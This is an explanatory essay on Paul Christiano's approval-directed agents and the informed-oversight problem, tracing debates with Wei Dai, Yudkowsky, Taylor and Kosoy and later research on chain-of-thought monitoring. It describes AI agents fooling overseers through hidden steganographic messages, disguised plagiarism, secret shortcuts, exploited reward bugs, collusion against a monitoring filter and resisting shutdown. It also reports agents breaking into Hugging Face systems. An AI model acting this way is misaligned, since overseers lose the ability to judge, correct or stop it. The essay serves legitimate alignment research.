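Christiano wrote that the scheme rested on three hopes. One is that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, even if explaining takes longer. He saw that this could be hard, since programmers can train a program to fly a drone by scoring its flights, but getting it to explain to a person why a particular motor command was right is much harder.

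Christiano also hoped that an operator with assistants could judge explanations as if she were as smart as they are. She could always do this trivially by copying their verdict, but he needed the operator and her assistants to learn to judge explanations without any outside signal telling them when they had got one right.

The last hope was that A could not learn to make proposals that are useless but immune to criticism. The operator can practise against such tricks by running the evaluation many times and fixing whatever goes wrong, but that doesn't help with a trick that causes a disaster the first time it works.

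In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano suggested that the overseer could use the helpers to moderate an argument between two agents with different proposals, instead of judging one proposal in isolation. One Arthur might argue for the flight through Frankfurt and another for a train the day before, and each would have a reason to tell Hugh what the other had left out. Helpers as capable as the proposer can also point out misunderstandings and correct Hugh's reasoning. Slightly weaker ones can search for flaws in the rating process before the proposal arrives. This preparation matters most for attacks that work immediately, such as a proposal that takes over Hugh's computer as soon as he opens it, because even a good rebuttal would come too late.

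Having several agents is much less useful if they cooperate against the overseer. An earlier version of Christiano's design passed everything A and B told the operator through a "watchdog", a filter slightly less intelligent than they were. He dropped it when he realized that A and B might communicate with the filter implicitly, so its lower intelligence was no guarantee, and he thought this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come". The same doubt applies to an argument between two Arthurs with the same training, who might share a blind spot or avoid raising a point that would hurt both. Christiano had no evidence either way, and as far as he knew, nobody had studied how people could work with one version of a learning system to understand the next.

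### Can anyone test the scheme safely?

Before Christiano proposed bootstrapping, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, had raised a problem with designs in which an AI relies on human minds to answer philosophical questions that its builders can't. In *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), he counted an earlier proposal of Christiano's among these designs. Such an AI seemed to need superhuman abilities before it could work out what those humans would conclude. There would then be no safe way to test it, and no clear reason why it wouldn't cause a disaster before it became good at philosophy.

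Wei Dai and Christiano took this up again in the comments around 2015, when Christiano was defending newer designs. Wei Dai thought that these too needed an AI that could accurately model a person from observations and past answers, then predict that person's considered judgments. A weak version would give useless answers, from which no one could learn how safe a strong version would be. A strong version might get out of control because of a bug.

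Christiano replied that the predictor didn't need to be superhuman and might even be less capable than a person. He asked Wei Dai to imagine himself as the AI, working for a superintelligent alien with very different values. Wei Dai could serve the alien well without a complete model of it by avoiding anything it would find terrible, gathering resources, and leaving it in control of them. A weak Arthur could start the same way, making simple predictions about Hugh, and programmers could watch what it did.

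Wei Dai accepted that he would probably behave well as long as the alien was smarter than him, but he worried about what would happen if the alien trusted him enough to upgrade him beyond its own level. He might then decide that his model of the alien's values was good enough to act on without asking, and be wrong in some subtle but disastrous way. He might also find a flaw in the setup and exploit it. His good behavior before the upgrade would be poor evidence of how he would behave afterwards.

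For Christiano, the question was whether a flaw becomes noticeable before it becomes exploitable. Suppose a bug allows a malicious answer to take over the computer and award itself a high score. If agent Z is smart enough to use the bug, then its predecessor Y, which is nearly as smart, can probably spot it and warn the overseer. A disaster would require a large gap between Z and everyone watching it, and bootstrapping is meant to prevent such gaps. This argument depends on the steps being small. An agent that comes out of training 1.5 times as able as its overseer, as in the ladder example, has no nearly equal predecessor to catch it. The argument also fails if Y has been waiting for the same chance as Z to exploit a bug. Christiano didn't see why that would happen with his reinforcement learning design, though he conceded that his question-answering design was hard to test.

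Wei Dai and Christiano didn't reach agreement. Dai distrusted theoretical assurances about very powerful systems and said he would take the risk only under time pressure, such as a race to build AI. Christiano partly agreed, writing that with no time pressure at all, the safest course would be for people to think for a very long time without using AI.

### Whether the overseer stays the same person

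Christiano worried that long reflection might change what Hugh cares about, and that a procedure that keeps giving him more powerful advisers could change him too. In the first 2014 essay, Christiano accepted that the overseer would change but expected the overseer's values to stay stable. He also expected the agent to want a wiser and better-informed overseer. He thought the process would reach the right result if the simple early overseers approved of moving to more powerful ones and could recognize a real improvement.

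Improvements are harder to recognize when they involve someone's values. Hugh may approve of every small change in his outlook and still arrive, after ten rounds, at views that would have horrified him at the start. Some of those changes might reflect things he was right to learn. Others might come from spending too long with very persuasive assistants, and the two kinds could feel the same to him. Asking the original Hugh to check the result wouldn't settle the question, because he would be judging someone with a far more capable team of advisers.

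Christiano's answer was to go slowly, because small changes are easier to predict than large ones and Hugh has better assistants at each round to help him examine the next change. Training on real ratings also limits how far he can drift. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano expected the overseer's reflection to consist of fairly short interactions with existing AI systems, lasting perhaps a week, because people have to carry them out to produce the training data. A week gives Hugh less time to change into someone else, but also to learn what Arthur knows. Christiano called it a big open question whether people would know enough after such a week to judge the AI's decisions.

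## The 2015 rule: an action people cannot understand is not taken

Bootstrapping gives Hugh better advisers, but Arthur still does only what Hugh, with their help, expects to turn out well. In *Act based agents* (2015), Christiano described this limit as a drawback that approval-directed agents share with imitation learners and narrow value learners. All three kinds of act-based agent have only as much foresight as the user.

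In the earlier chess example, a rook sacrifice wins in fifteen moves, but Hugh can't see why. An approval-directed agent doesn't play it. An imitation learner doesn't either, because it plays the safer move that Hugh would tell it to play. A narrow value learner works out what Hugh wants the next few moves to achieve, perhaps an open file for his queen and no loss of material, and looks for the best move for that purpose. It may find a neater way to open the file than Hugh would have, and it may correct slips that he would recognize as slips. But it won't replace his near-term aims with very different ones that would serve his long-term aim better, so it doesn't sacrifice the rook either.

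Christiano saw this limit as both a safeguard and a drawback. In the future he described, people become more capable alongside their AI systems, which help them do whatever they want at the time. If people "can't understand how an action helps them achieve their goals", the system doesn't take it. In the 2014 essay, Hugh only had to expect a good result, but here he has to understand how the action leads to it.

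The rule doesn't quite follow from the designs, though Christiano wrote as if it did. Hugh takes pills without knowing how they work because he trusts his doctor, so he would tell an assistant to fetch them and would rate fetching them highly. Similarly, any of the three agents could do things Hugh doesn't understand if he is willing to trust its advice. The rule holds only if Hugh withholds approval from whatever he can't follow and the agent learns that he does. Withholding approval in this way permanently rules out many things an AI could do, as Christiano said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*.

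### Users who can keep up

Christiano wrote that for act-based agents to behave wisely, their users must be wise and roughly the intellectual peers of the systems they use. He admitted that this sounds demanding but thought it might be realistic. Users can get help from other act-based agents, as in bootstrapping, or hand the job to people they trust, as they already do with engineers at Google. They also don't need to be quite as clever as the machine. He thought it seemed fine for a person to take a few days to make or check a decision that an AI system makes in a few seconds.

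A hypothetical machine that makes a decision every three seconds, day and night, makes 28,800 a day. If a person needs three days to check each decision, checking them all would occupy 86,400 people. Checking one in ten thousand would occupy about nine, but the machine would have to predict what they would have said about the rest. The rule is therefore practical only if the machine can tell from a few thousand examples what people would and wouldn't understand.

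Extra time also helps with only some kinds of difficulty. In three days, Hugh can work through the opponent's replies to a chess move one at a time, but he can't learn enough physics to follow an argument about a new kind of reactor. An afternoon with a good assistant may not help him much either. Christiano said users need to be "within striking distance" of their systems, but he didn't say how to measure that distance or notice that a system had moved beyond it.

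Delegation changes the rule too. If Hugh trusts an engineer to approve his software, the engineer has to understand what the software does, but Hugh doesn't. Hugh has to understand enough about the engineer to know that the trust is deserved, and people often misjudge this.

Christiano intended this approach to be temporary. He expected human involvement to work, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then, by which time he thought everything written about AI would be obsolete. He saw no strong case for planning further ahead. He also thought the most common hopeful picture of AI's long-term future might be one in which machines help people, who stay in charge and understand what is going on, although few people had thought seriously about what that would look like or how to bring it about.

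### Two boxes and two standards

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano set a different standard. He wrote that to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it, he would need to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". His example was the pair of boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Adding numbers to the example makes both parts of the standard clearer.

Suppose the diamond is at first equally likely to be in either box, and Hugh rates a choice of box by how likely he thinks it is to be right. Arthur notices a scratch on box A that is twice as likely to be there if the diamond is in A. The odds are now two to one in favor of A. Then Arthur weighs the boxes and gets a reading that is four times as likely if the diamond is in B. The odds become two to four, so there is a two-thirds chance that the diamond is in B.

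| What Hugh knows when he rates | Rating Arthur expects for A | Rating Arthur expects for B | Arthur's choice | Chance of getting the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scratch | 0.67 | 0.33 | A | 0.33 |
| The scratch and the weight | 0.33 | 0.67 | B | 0.67 |
| The scratch, the weight and what is in the boxes | 0.33 | 0.67 | B | 0.67 |

If Hugh knows only about the scratch, Arthur predicts that he will favor A and chooses the worse box, even though Arthur has the evidence that points to B. If Hugh has both pieces of evidence, predicting his opinion leads Arthur to the better box. Letting Hugh look inside the boxes wouldn't improve Arthur's choice. Hugh would then give one box a 1 and the other a 0, but Arthur doesn't know which, so it still expects 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B.

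The general fact is a standard one in probability theory. Write *D* for the event that the diamond is in A. If Hugh's evidence includes all of Arthur's, then

E[ P(*D* | Hugh's evidence) | Arthur's evidence ] = P(*D* | Arthur's evidence).

In words, Arthur's best guess about Hugh's opinion equals Arthur's own best opinion. The equation assumes that both of them reason correctly from the same starting probabilities. Christiano added that Hugh should think for at least as long as Arthur does, because Hugh could see the weight and not work out what it implies.

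The boxes also show how much this standard differs from the comprehensibility rule. If Hugh knows only about the scratch, he understands how choosing A helps him get the diamond, because the scratched box seems more likely to hold it. The choice passes the rule but is still a bad one given what Arthur knows. The rule alone therefore does not protect against Arthur leaving out a fact.

The two can also disagree the other way round. Suppose Arthur has records of a million earlier pairs of boxes, in which a certain pattern in the wood grain marked the right box nine times out of ten, for reasons nobody knows. If Hugh has the records and has checked the count, he knows everything Arthur knows and can rate the box 0.9. Under a strict reading of the rule, he should refuse because he can't explain what the grain has to do with the diamond. Under a looser reading, he only needs to understand that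 the pattern has been reliable. Many predictions by machine-learning systems also rely on patterns nobody can explain, and Christiano didn't say which reading he intended.

For a capable system, the knowledge standard is usually much harder to meet than the rule, since Hugh has to know everything that bears on the choice, while the rule asks him to follow only one explanation of it. Christiano nevertheless introduced the knowledge standard as modest because he was comparing it with judging the whole future of the universe. He also valued it because people could carry out this sort of reflection with help from AI systems, which made his scheme something engineers "could literally build today".

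### Why a rough model of the user might do

Both standards describe what Hugh should look for when he rates an action, but they wouldn't help if Arthur badly misjudged what Hugh wanted. Christiano's best argument for act-based agents is that Arthur doesn't need to judge this very well.

In an example he gave on Arbital, a user tells an AI system to "paint all the cars pink". As with Hugh's request for a flight, an act-based agent treats the sentence as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, so it matters whose cars they are as well as how many get painted. The agent's designers don't have to list such considerations, because the agent learns them as part of learning what the user approves of.

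Suppose that three versions of Arthur each have a false belief about Hugh. One thinks Hugh cares more about money than he does, another that he enjoys long layovers, and the third that he has endless patience. They would book him different flights. But all three can predict that he would want to hear about a two-thousand-pound purchase before it happens, and that he would be furious if someone lied to him about the price. So all three ask him first, and his answers correct their false beliefs. All three are inside Christiano's crater. An error survives only if it makes Arthur think that Hugh wouldn't want to be asked.

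Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave another reason to prefer this approach. Some researchers hoped to infer a person's real values from their behavior and then have a machine pursue those values. Taylor doubted that this would work, because no feedback would show the researchers that their method had inferred the wrong values, so they would more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first attempt. Programmers can, however, test short-term predictions of what a person will do or say against what the person does or says.

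Christiano also thought a central advantage of act-based agents was that they can start with a faulty decision theory and let people correct it, and he thought nobody had offered a strong response.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky doubted that the wrong interpretations would be so harmless. He worried that a machine might predict approval of something lethal. In the comments on Arbital, Christiano replied that such a prediction would be comically bad.

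Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at greater length over a design that Yudkowsky called a genie, a system that carries out orders one at a time and checks with its user along the way. Christiano proposed a way to turn any safe genie into an act-based agent. The new system would behave like the genie but consult the user only occasionally. The rest of the time, it would predict the user's reply and act on that prediction. Christiano claimed that if the user behaved sensibly, the new system could fail catastrophically only if the genie would have done so too, or if the new system made an obviously and badly wrong prediction. He set aside the possibility that the system might come to believe it was in a simulation whose user was about to be replaced by something hostile.

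Yudkowsky objected to the word "obviously". He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and a machine can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The machine predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. This seems absurd to the person, since red is nothing like white, but the prediction was reasonable after nine red barrels. To a machine, a lethal plan might be like the tenth barrel, with nothing in its data to show that this case is different.

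He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose that in each of a hundred rounds Hugh has an independent 1% chance of raising some vital objection. A machine that always predicts his most likely reply will predict every time that he doesn't object. Each prediction is 99% likely to be right, but the chance that Hugh would have objected at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The arithmetic is less of a problem for an agent that maximizes an expected rating, as Arthur does, because Arthur doesn't round a 1% chance of a vital objection down to zero. If Hugh has rated by the stakes, as in the bridge example, a 1% chance of disaster is enough to make Arthur stop or ask. Christiano had similarly suggested training a model to pick out instructions that have a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection from a person. But maximizing an expected rating protects Hugh only if Arthur's probabilities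 are good in unfamiliar cases, and for the tenth barrel they aren't.

Christiano's main reply was that mistakes about people wouldn't be catastrophic. A machine that gets Hugh slightly wrong does things he doesn't want for a while, as it would after any other mistake about its task. Christiano thought disaster required an intelligent system working toward alien goals, and he didn't see how a misprediction would produce one. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming what he needed to show. He expected an approval-directed design to search so hard for approval that it would find proposals Hugh would approve by mistake. Arthur's prediction would then be right, and the action would still kill Hugh. Yudkowsky said that a design that never killed anyone except through an error of prediction would solve the whole problem in principle, and he didn't think Christiano had one.

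Christiano said he and Yudkowsky disagreed about learning. He wanted to turn almost every safety problem, such as avoiding plans with huge side effects, into something a machine could learn from people's judgments. Yudkowsky didn't expect these things to be easy to learn.

### The 2016 exchange

In 2016 Taylor recorded a conversation about act-based and goal-directed systems, and the discussion that followed produced a more detailed account of how a usually accurate predictor could make a lethal mistake. Participants disagreed about whether people need to understand goal-directed reasoning before they can safely build a machine that predicts people. One was puzzled by this claim, because engineers will build predictors for all sorts of systems they don't fully understand, and asked why people should be an exception.

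Taylor's answer drew on the views of Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. Fully simulating Hugh's brain would take too much computation, so a predictor might instead infer his goals and use its own planning ability to predict how he would pursue them. Suppose it is excellent at planning but only fair at inferring goals. It does well in training because its inferences are usually close, but in an unfamiliar situation it occasionally infers the wrong goal and produces an excellent plan for something Hugh never wanted. On Taylor's account, a very accurate predictor would be safe, but a fairly accurate one might not be. She said that she wasn't completely sold on the argument and was trying to state it in its strongest form.

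Christiano accepted much of this, including that a machine able to predict intelligent people would probably contain something that reasons toward goals, and that building one is as dangerous as building any other powerful AI. He disagreed about what researchers should do next. If a model of Hugh uses a bad decision theory, he argued, a closely related model uses a better one and makes better predictions, so training will switch to the better model once it has examples on which the two differ. He regarded a wrong decision theory as a mild fault, and thought that designers who couldn't cope with it had no chance of handling a malicious system.

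He had argued along the same lines in *Abstract approval-direction*. A bad internal theory could cause lasting harm only while the machine was choosing a single action, before anyone could correct it. The only way he could think of for this to happen was extortion inside the machine, where someone threatens a component, such as the part that manages memory, into forgetting a critical fact. He didn't take it very seriously. His reply about training is weaker against Taylor's example, though, since the first situation in which a bad model behaves differently from a good one may also be the one in which the bad model's plan does its damage.

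Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected to relying on people's short-term judgment, which she compared to giving an ape control of nuclear missiles. She thought a system built this way might hold off a hostile AI for some time but probably wouldn't lead to anything good in the long run. She granted that maximizing approval gives a machine less reason to take over the world, but said such a machine could still produce an idea so catchy that it spreads through people like a virus.

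Kosoy preferred to infer a utility function, a single scale that ranks possible outcomes, from how a person behaves. People who notice a bias in their own conduct usually think "that was stupid of me", which suggested to her that real preferences lie underneath the mistakes. Christiano doubted that even his own behavior fit any fixed ranking of states of the world, because people's preferences change over time, conflict with one another and depend on the options available. Kosoy eventually conceded that one might define preferences over a machine's actions by what a person would conclude after very long deliberation, although she saw difficulties with that too.

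### Preferences on reflection

Kosoy's worry about the ape concerns the judgments people would make today, and Christiano later explained that he hadn't meant those. In a 2019 discussion he distinguished preferences as elicited, which are what Hugh says when asked, from preferences on reflection, which are roughly what Hugh would say after an ideal process of thinking it over. He said that his essay on act-based agents was correct if "preferences" meant preferences on reflection. These were still short-term preferences because they concerned what should happen next, but a reflective Hugh would rank the options by their consequences, including distant ones.

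In chess, Hugh's elicited preference is to keep the rook. His short-term preference on reflection ranks moves by the true probability of winning after each one, so sacrificing the rook comes first because it forces a win. An agent that follows this preference gives up the rook, to Hugh's dismay.

Christiano had a good reason for the reflective reading. Hugh wants to stay in control of his affairs, but he can't always tell whether he is. If Arthur chose what news Hugh saw, Hugh might wrongly feel in control. Arthur should therefore aim for what Hugh would call being in control if he understood the situation. The same applies to a preference to be well informed. Christiano also acknowledged that reflection could go wrong, for example by leaving someone selfish and opposed to what they value now.

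On this reading, the comprehensibility rule is a much weaker veto, because Hugh's failure to understand an action no longer blocks it if he would have endorsed it after enough thought. Christiano added that the three learners are limited to what their overseer can do. They were meant for one step in a larger process that keeps strengthening the overseer, and the system people finally use would follow the judgments of something smarter than any of them. The limit then applies to an overseer made of people and machines, and the person who receives the flight or the reactor may understand very little about it.

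Others in the discussion tried to specify how much Hugh still had to understand. One proposal was to call an action understandable if Hugh himself grasps the reasons for it, and evaluable if he can take part in some procedure, with AI assistants, that produces a sound score for it. Wei Dai guessed that Christiano needed actions only to be evaluable. Christiano said he didn't use the words that way, and that people with AI help might be a reasonable way to capture preferences on reflection but weren't the definition of them.

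Wei Dai worried that if Arthur concluded, rightly or wrongly, that Hugh would on reflection want it to keep running, it would resist when the actual Hugh tried to switch it off. Researchers at MIRI had used the word "corrigible" for an agent that lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Christiano agreed that whether an agent like Arthur is corrigible depends on what people want on reflection, and said designers might want to make it always obey the off switch as a precaution. He expected that a well-calibrated agent that understood people well enough to follow the discussion would be right on average if it ever decided not to defer.

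Wei Dai pointed out that for that to be true, Arthur must have learned how Hugh would reflect, as well as his present wish to be able to switch it off, and must have the right Hugh in mind. Christiano agreed that the agent still has to be trying to do the right thing, and he thought the plan was most likely to fail there. The reflective reading also gives up some of the advantage Taylor had seen in short-term predictions. A programmer can ask Hugh what he thinks of the rook sacrifice today, but finding out what he would think after a year of study with expert help requires giving him the year and the help.

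## The 2016 revision: the overseer must know what the agent knows

By early 2016, Christiano no longer assumed that programmers would write Arthur's reasoning by hand. He expected them to train Arthur, so Hugh would see Arthur's proposals but not the reasoning behind them. The two-box example had already shown that Hugh's opinion is a good guide only if he has Arthur's evidence. Christiano now needed a way for Hugh to get that evidence from a system that nobody had designed to share it.

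### Why the question changed

In a note he added to the 2014 essay, Christiano withdrew his early doubts about black-box search and changed his main priority. He now wanted either to make the design work for agents produced by such a search or to understand exactly what prevents this.

The standard he set in *Concrete approval-directed agents* helps to explain the change. If engineers can automate a task with a given amount of resources, he wanted an approval-directed agent to do it with not much more, and in a way its operator would accept. For example, if engineers can train a system that would design a rocket when doing so helped it make more paperclips, they should also be able to get a rocket design from it without side effects they would object to. A method that works only for hand-written programs does not meet this standard if the most capable systems come from training.

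Training also removes the protection of internal approval, which would have kept Arthur from ever starting to "look for itineraries that confuse Hugh". Gradient descent makes highly rated outputs more likely, whatever calculation produced them. If a network finds attractive itineraries by, in effect, looking for Hugh's blind spots, training strengthens that calculation without Hugh ever rating it. Christiano's example was an agent that searches for unknown security holes in order to give itself the highest approval, a search Hugh would rate very low if he could see it.

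Christiano wondered whether engineers could change training so that feedback also shapes the internal processes, or perhaps put the reasoning about how to earn approval into a separate module with extra requirements. He left these ideas for later research. He planned to keep Arthur's memory as a written description of the situation, and Hugh would rate forgetting something or making a note like any other action. This keeps what Arthur carries from one step to the next readable, but not what it works out within a step.

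### What the rating has to estimate

Christiano took up the problem in two essays from early 2016, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*. An agent A (here Arthur) receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The output's true value to the overseer is *U*(*x*, *y*). Nobody can look this value up, so the overseer B (here Hugh together with all his helpers) gives A a reward *B*(*x*, *y*), its best estimate of *U*.

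Training makes Arthur produce the *y* that it expects to earn the most. This is also the most valuable *y*, as far as Arthur can tell, if for every *y* it could produce

E[ *B*(*x*, *y*) | what A knows ] = E[ *U*(*x*, *y*) | what A knows ].

jessicat, in *Informed oversight*, an article last edited on 24 March 2016, calls such a *B* an efficient estimate relative to A. As with the two boxes, Hugh can still make mistakes, provided that Arthur can't tell in advance which outputs he will overrate.

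Even if Hugh reasons better than Arthur, he may not know everything that Arthur knows. He can work out anything that Arthur can, but he may not have done so. While choosing *y*, Arthur may think of something that Hugh doesn't, and even a much smarter Hugh may not know which of a billion possible thoughts it was.

In one of jessicat's examples, Arthur solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands in only part of the grid. Hugh wants to reward partial grids that can be completed. He is good at Sudoku and quickly finds ten solutions, but if the puzzle has a billion, probably none of them matches what Arthur handed in. Arthur therefore knows that the partial grid is good, but Hugh doesn't. Hugh can easily fix this by rewarding Arthur only when he also supplies the rest of the grid, which an honest Arthur is glad to do.

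A second example has no such remedy. Hugh wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Steganography can hide a message in tiny variations of color that no one can distinguish from noise. If Hugh can't tell which pictures contain messages, he has to pay the same for all of them, and his payments give Arthur no reason to leave the messages out. Arthur could prove that a picture contains a message by showing how to extract it, but it has no short proof that a picture contains none.

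A commenter on *Informed oversight*, Arbital's copy of the article, argued that an overseer can easily give an agent a reason to reveal a short argument that its output is good. The commenter said the difficulty is getting the agent to reveal arguments against its output, and that realistic decisions have arguments on both sides.

### The plagiarized story

Christiano's example of a negative argument is plagiarism. Suppose Hugh asks Arthur for an original story. Arthur has read far more stories than Hugh and can write a new one or disguise an old one. Even if Hugh is the better writer and critic, to recognize a copy he has to find its source among everything Arthur has read, while Arthur only has to remember which story it used.

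Suppose Hugh gives original stories an average score of 0.6. He gives a disguised copy of a good forgotten story 0.9 if he doesn't notice the copying and 0 if he does. If he catches a fraction *d* of the copies, their average score is 0.9(1 − *d*), which is more than 0.6 if he catches fewer than one in three.

Catching half of the copies may not be enough, even though it lowers the average reward for copying to 0.45. Suppose the overseer recognizes every copy that keeps the original wording but none that changes the names, the setting and the order of events. Arthur still earns 0.9 for each disguised copy, so training teaches him to disguise his copying rather than to stop.

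### A shortcut in the oracle

Christiano also considered the problem in an oracle model. In computer science, an oracle is a box that returns an output for any input and reveals nothing else. In this model, he counted only how many times each party has to use the box, regardless of how clever anyone is.

One concrete version of the model uses an oracle O that scrambles its inputs. Hugh gives Arthur a 20-digit binary string *x*, and Arthur has to find a 160-digit binary string *y* for which O(*y*) begins with *x*. The honest method is to try one *y* after another. Each has a one in 2²⁰ chance of passing, so Arthur needs about a million queries. Hugh needs one query to check the answer.

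Whoever built the box also gave it a hidden shortcut that depends on a secret string *z* of 160 digits, which Arthur knows. If Arthur gives the box *z* followed by two copies of *x*, it returns a string that passes Hugh's check, so he can get the answer *y* = O(*zxx*) with a single query. Suppose Hugh would object to such an answer as strongly as to a copied story, so that *U* is 1 for an answer found by searching and 0 for one from the shortcut.

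Hugh can't tell the two apart by looking at *y*, because about 2¹⁴⁰ strings pass the check for any given *x* and nothing distinguishes O(*zxx*) from the others. He could expose the shortcut by finding *z* and repeating Arthur's query, but there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible strings, roughly 10⁴⁸. Even if he makes a million times as many queries as an honest Arthur, his chance of finding *z* is about one in 10³⁶. Hugh therefore has to give both kinds of answer the same reward. Since cheating saves Arthur a million queries, training favors it if queries carry any penalty.

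The model assumes that Arthur has *z*, though training would be no more likely than Hugh to find such a string by luck. The assumption is more natural for the story, because Arthur can pick up an obscure plot by reading it. Hugh could keep a copy of everything Arthur reads. He would then have to search a library instead of 2¹⁶⁰ strings, and the hard part would be recognizing the source of a well-disguised copy. The model therefore rules out a general method that works from outputs alone, but it doesn't show that every actual agent has a secret of this kind.

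### Reading the computation

If Hugh could watch Arthur use the box, he would catch the cheat immediately, because he would see one query, containing *z*, instead of the million he expected. The remedy is to give Hugh access to Arthur's thoughts as well as its output. jessicat objected that this requires Hugh to understand something about how Arthur's mind is built, and wanted a solution that assumed much less. A neural network consists of billions of numbers with no list of labelled queries, so Hugh could have every number without knowing which ones encode the source of the story.

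Researchers have made some progress since then. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied three openly available models and found that the results depended on the task. When the models reasoned about security flaws in software, the researchers found relevant information inside them, and switching off the parts that held it changed the models' behavior. Yet a monitor given the correct answers did no better than always guessing the most common verdict. When an appeal to authority swayed the models on factual questions, the monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Finding traces of what a model knows therefore does not always help an overseer judge it, and is not always necessary for judging it well.

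### A separate explainer

Hugh could instead train another system to explain Arthur's stories to him, and reward it for being informative. Its reward doesn't depend on the stories' ratings, so exposing a copied story wouldn't lower it. But the explainer also has to know that the story is copied, and in the oracle model, an explainer without *z* can't detect this any better than Hugh can. An exact duplicate of Arthur would have *z* and could expose the copying with a single query, provided that Hugh can train it to do so without its cooperating with the original.

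The usefulness of an outside explainer therefore depends on whether a model has information about itself that others can't easily get, which researchers call privileged access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, as the target to be explained. The researchers used existing tools to find which kinds of text activate particular features inside it, then trained several models to describe those kinds of text. On new features, a copy of the target scored 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family, scored 70, and the better version of a much larger Llama model scored 74. On a harder kind of internal data that they had not seen in training, the three models scored 50, 21 and 34 on a different measure.

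Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, did about as well as the target itself. So an explainer apparently needs to resemble the agent closely but doesn't have to be the agent. This is encouraging for Hugh, but the researchers trained their explainers on answers they already had from other tools, and Hugh has no such answers for the facts he most needs.

Other experiments on privileged access have had conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned to predict how each would behave if someone changed the prompt. A model trained on data about the other predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model itself did. By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that a model's own explanations helped to predict its behavior more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. The advantage also appeared in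 models that don't write out their reasoning first. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study in which models guessed their own sampling temperature, which sets how random their output is, no better than they guessed that of other models, so some of what looks like self-knowledge may be general knowledge about language models.

### Paying Arthur to explain itself

Since Arthur already knows where the story came from, Hugh could pay it to tell him. Arthur would produce a story and an explanation, and receive

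approval + λ × informativeness,

where informativeness measures how much the explanation tells Hugh about the story, and λ is the weight he gives it.

Suppose admitting to a copy earns 1 for informativeness, since it changes Hugh's view completely, and explaining an original story earns 0.2. A copy that Arthur admits to gets no approval. The other ratings are as before, and Hugh still misses every careful copy.

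| What Arthur does | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and keeps quiet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Copies and admits it | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Writes an original and explains it | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a small weight, admitting the copying loses Arthur more approval than it gains, so Arthur keeps quiet. With a large weight, Arthur copies *because* it will then have something to admit. Christiano worried that a large weight would lead the agent to choose actions because they were rich in information, whether or not they were any good. With these numbers, no weight leads Arthur to write an original story. It copies silently for any λ below 0.9 and openly for any λ above that.

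Other numbers allow a compromise. If a silent copy earned only 0.65, any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 would make the original story the best choice. But to find that range, Hugh would have to know how much an unnoticed cheat earns, and he would have to find a new range for every kind of task.

Engineers could also train the two outputs with separate gradients, using approval to adjust the story and informativeness to adjust the explanation. The explaining part then isn't penalized for admitting that the story is copied. But if Hugh reads the explanation before he rates the story, training favors stories whose faults the explanation leaves out, and Arthur gets better at cheating in ways that it can't put into words. If he rates the story first, the explanation doesn't improve the rating. In a single network, the story and the explanation also share many parameters, so training one changes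 the other. Splitting the network in two would avoid this, but the explainer would again be a separate system that may not know what Arthur knows.

### Saunders's proposal

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, William Saunders suggested letting the overseer, Hugh, learn from one episode to the next. Hugh rates an action before reading its explanation, but he can use every explanation he has read before. He also rewards only information that is new to him.

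The first time Arthur copies a story from a forgotten magazine and admits it, it earns 0.9 for the story and the full reward for the explanation, so it does best to reveal the trick. If it tries the trick again, Hugh recognizes it, and both the story and the explanation earn little. Arthur has no reason to save the trick for later, because each story is a separate episode and training counts only the reward within it. Arthur no longer has to choose between explaining honestly and earning approval, and it gives up each trick after explaining it well enough.

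This works well in the oracle model because once Arthur reveals *z*, Hugh can expose the shortcut for any *x* with one query. For stories, it depends on how far an explanation generalizes. If Hugh learns only that one story came from one magazine, Arthur can switch to another magazine. If Hugh learns that Arthur takes plots from out-of-print magazines, he can get the archives and check all later stories against them.

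Saunders pointed out several weaknesses in the proposal. Training becomes much harder, because Arthur earns a high reward only once for each type of explanation. Arthur may also learn to perform a trick before it learns to explain it, and nobody can detect the trick in the meantime. The proposal doesn't help with tricks that Arthur can't explain in a way that covers similar cases. It also gives Arthur full reward for the first bad action of each kind, which is acceptable for a copied story but not for an action that does lasting damage.

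### What stated reasoning reveals

Many language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like what Hugh was missing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still defines informed oversight much as Christiano did, and also requires the overseer to be right whenever it endorses an output. The overseer has to know even the things that the system knows but can't explain. Even then, it wouldn't catch harm that the system didn't foresee. The document calls the approach tractable in principle and leaves open whether it will work in practice.

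Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, judged that reading these texts for signs of bad intent was promising but imperfect, and that the opportunity might be fragile. The strongest case for this monitoring comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

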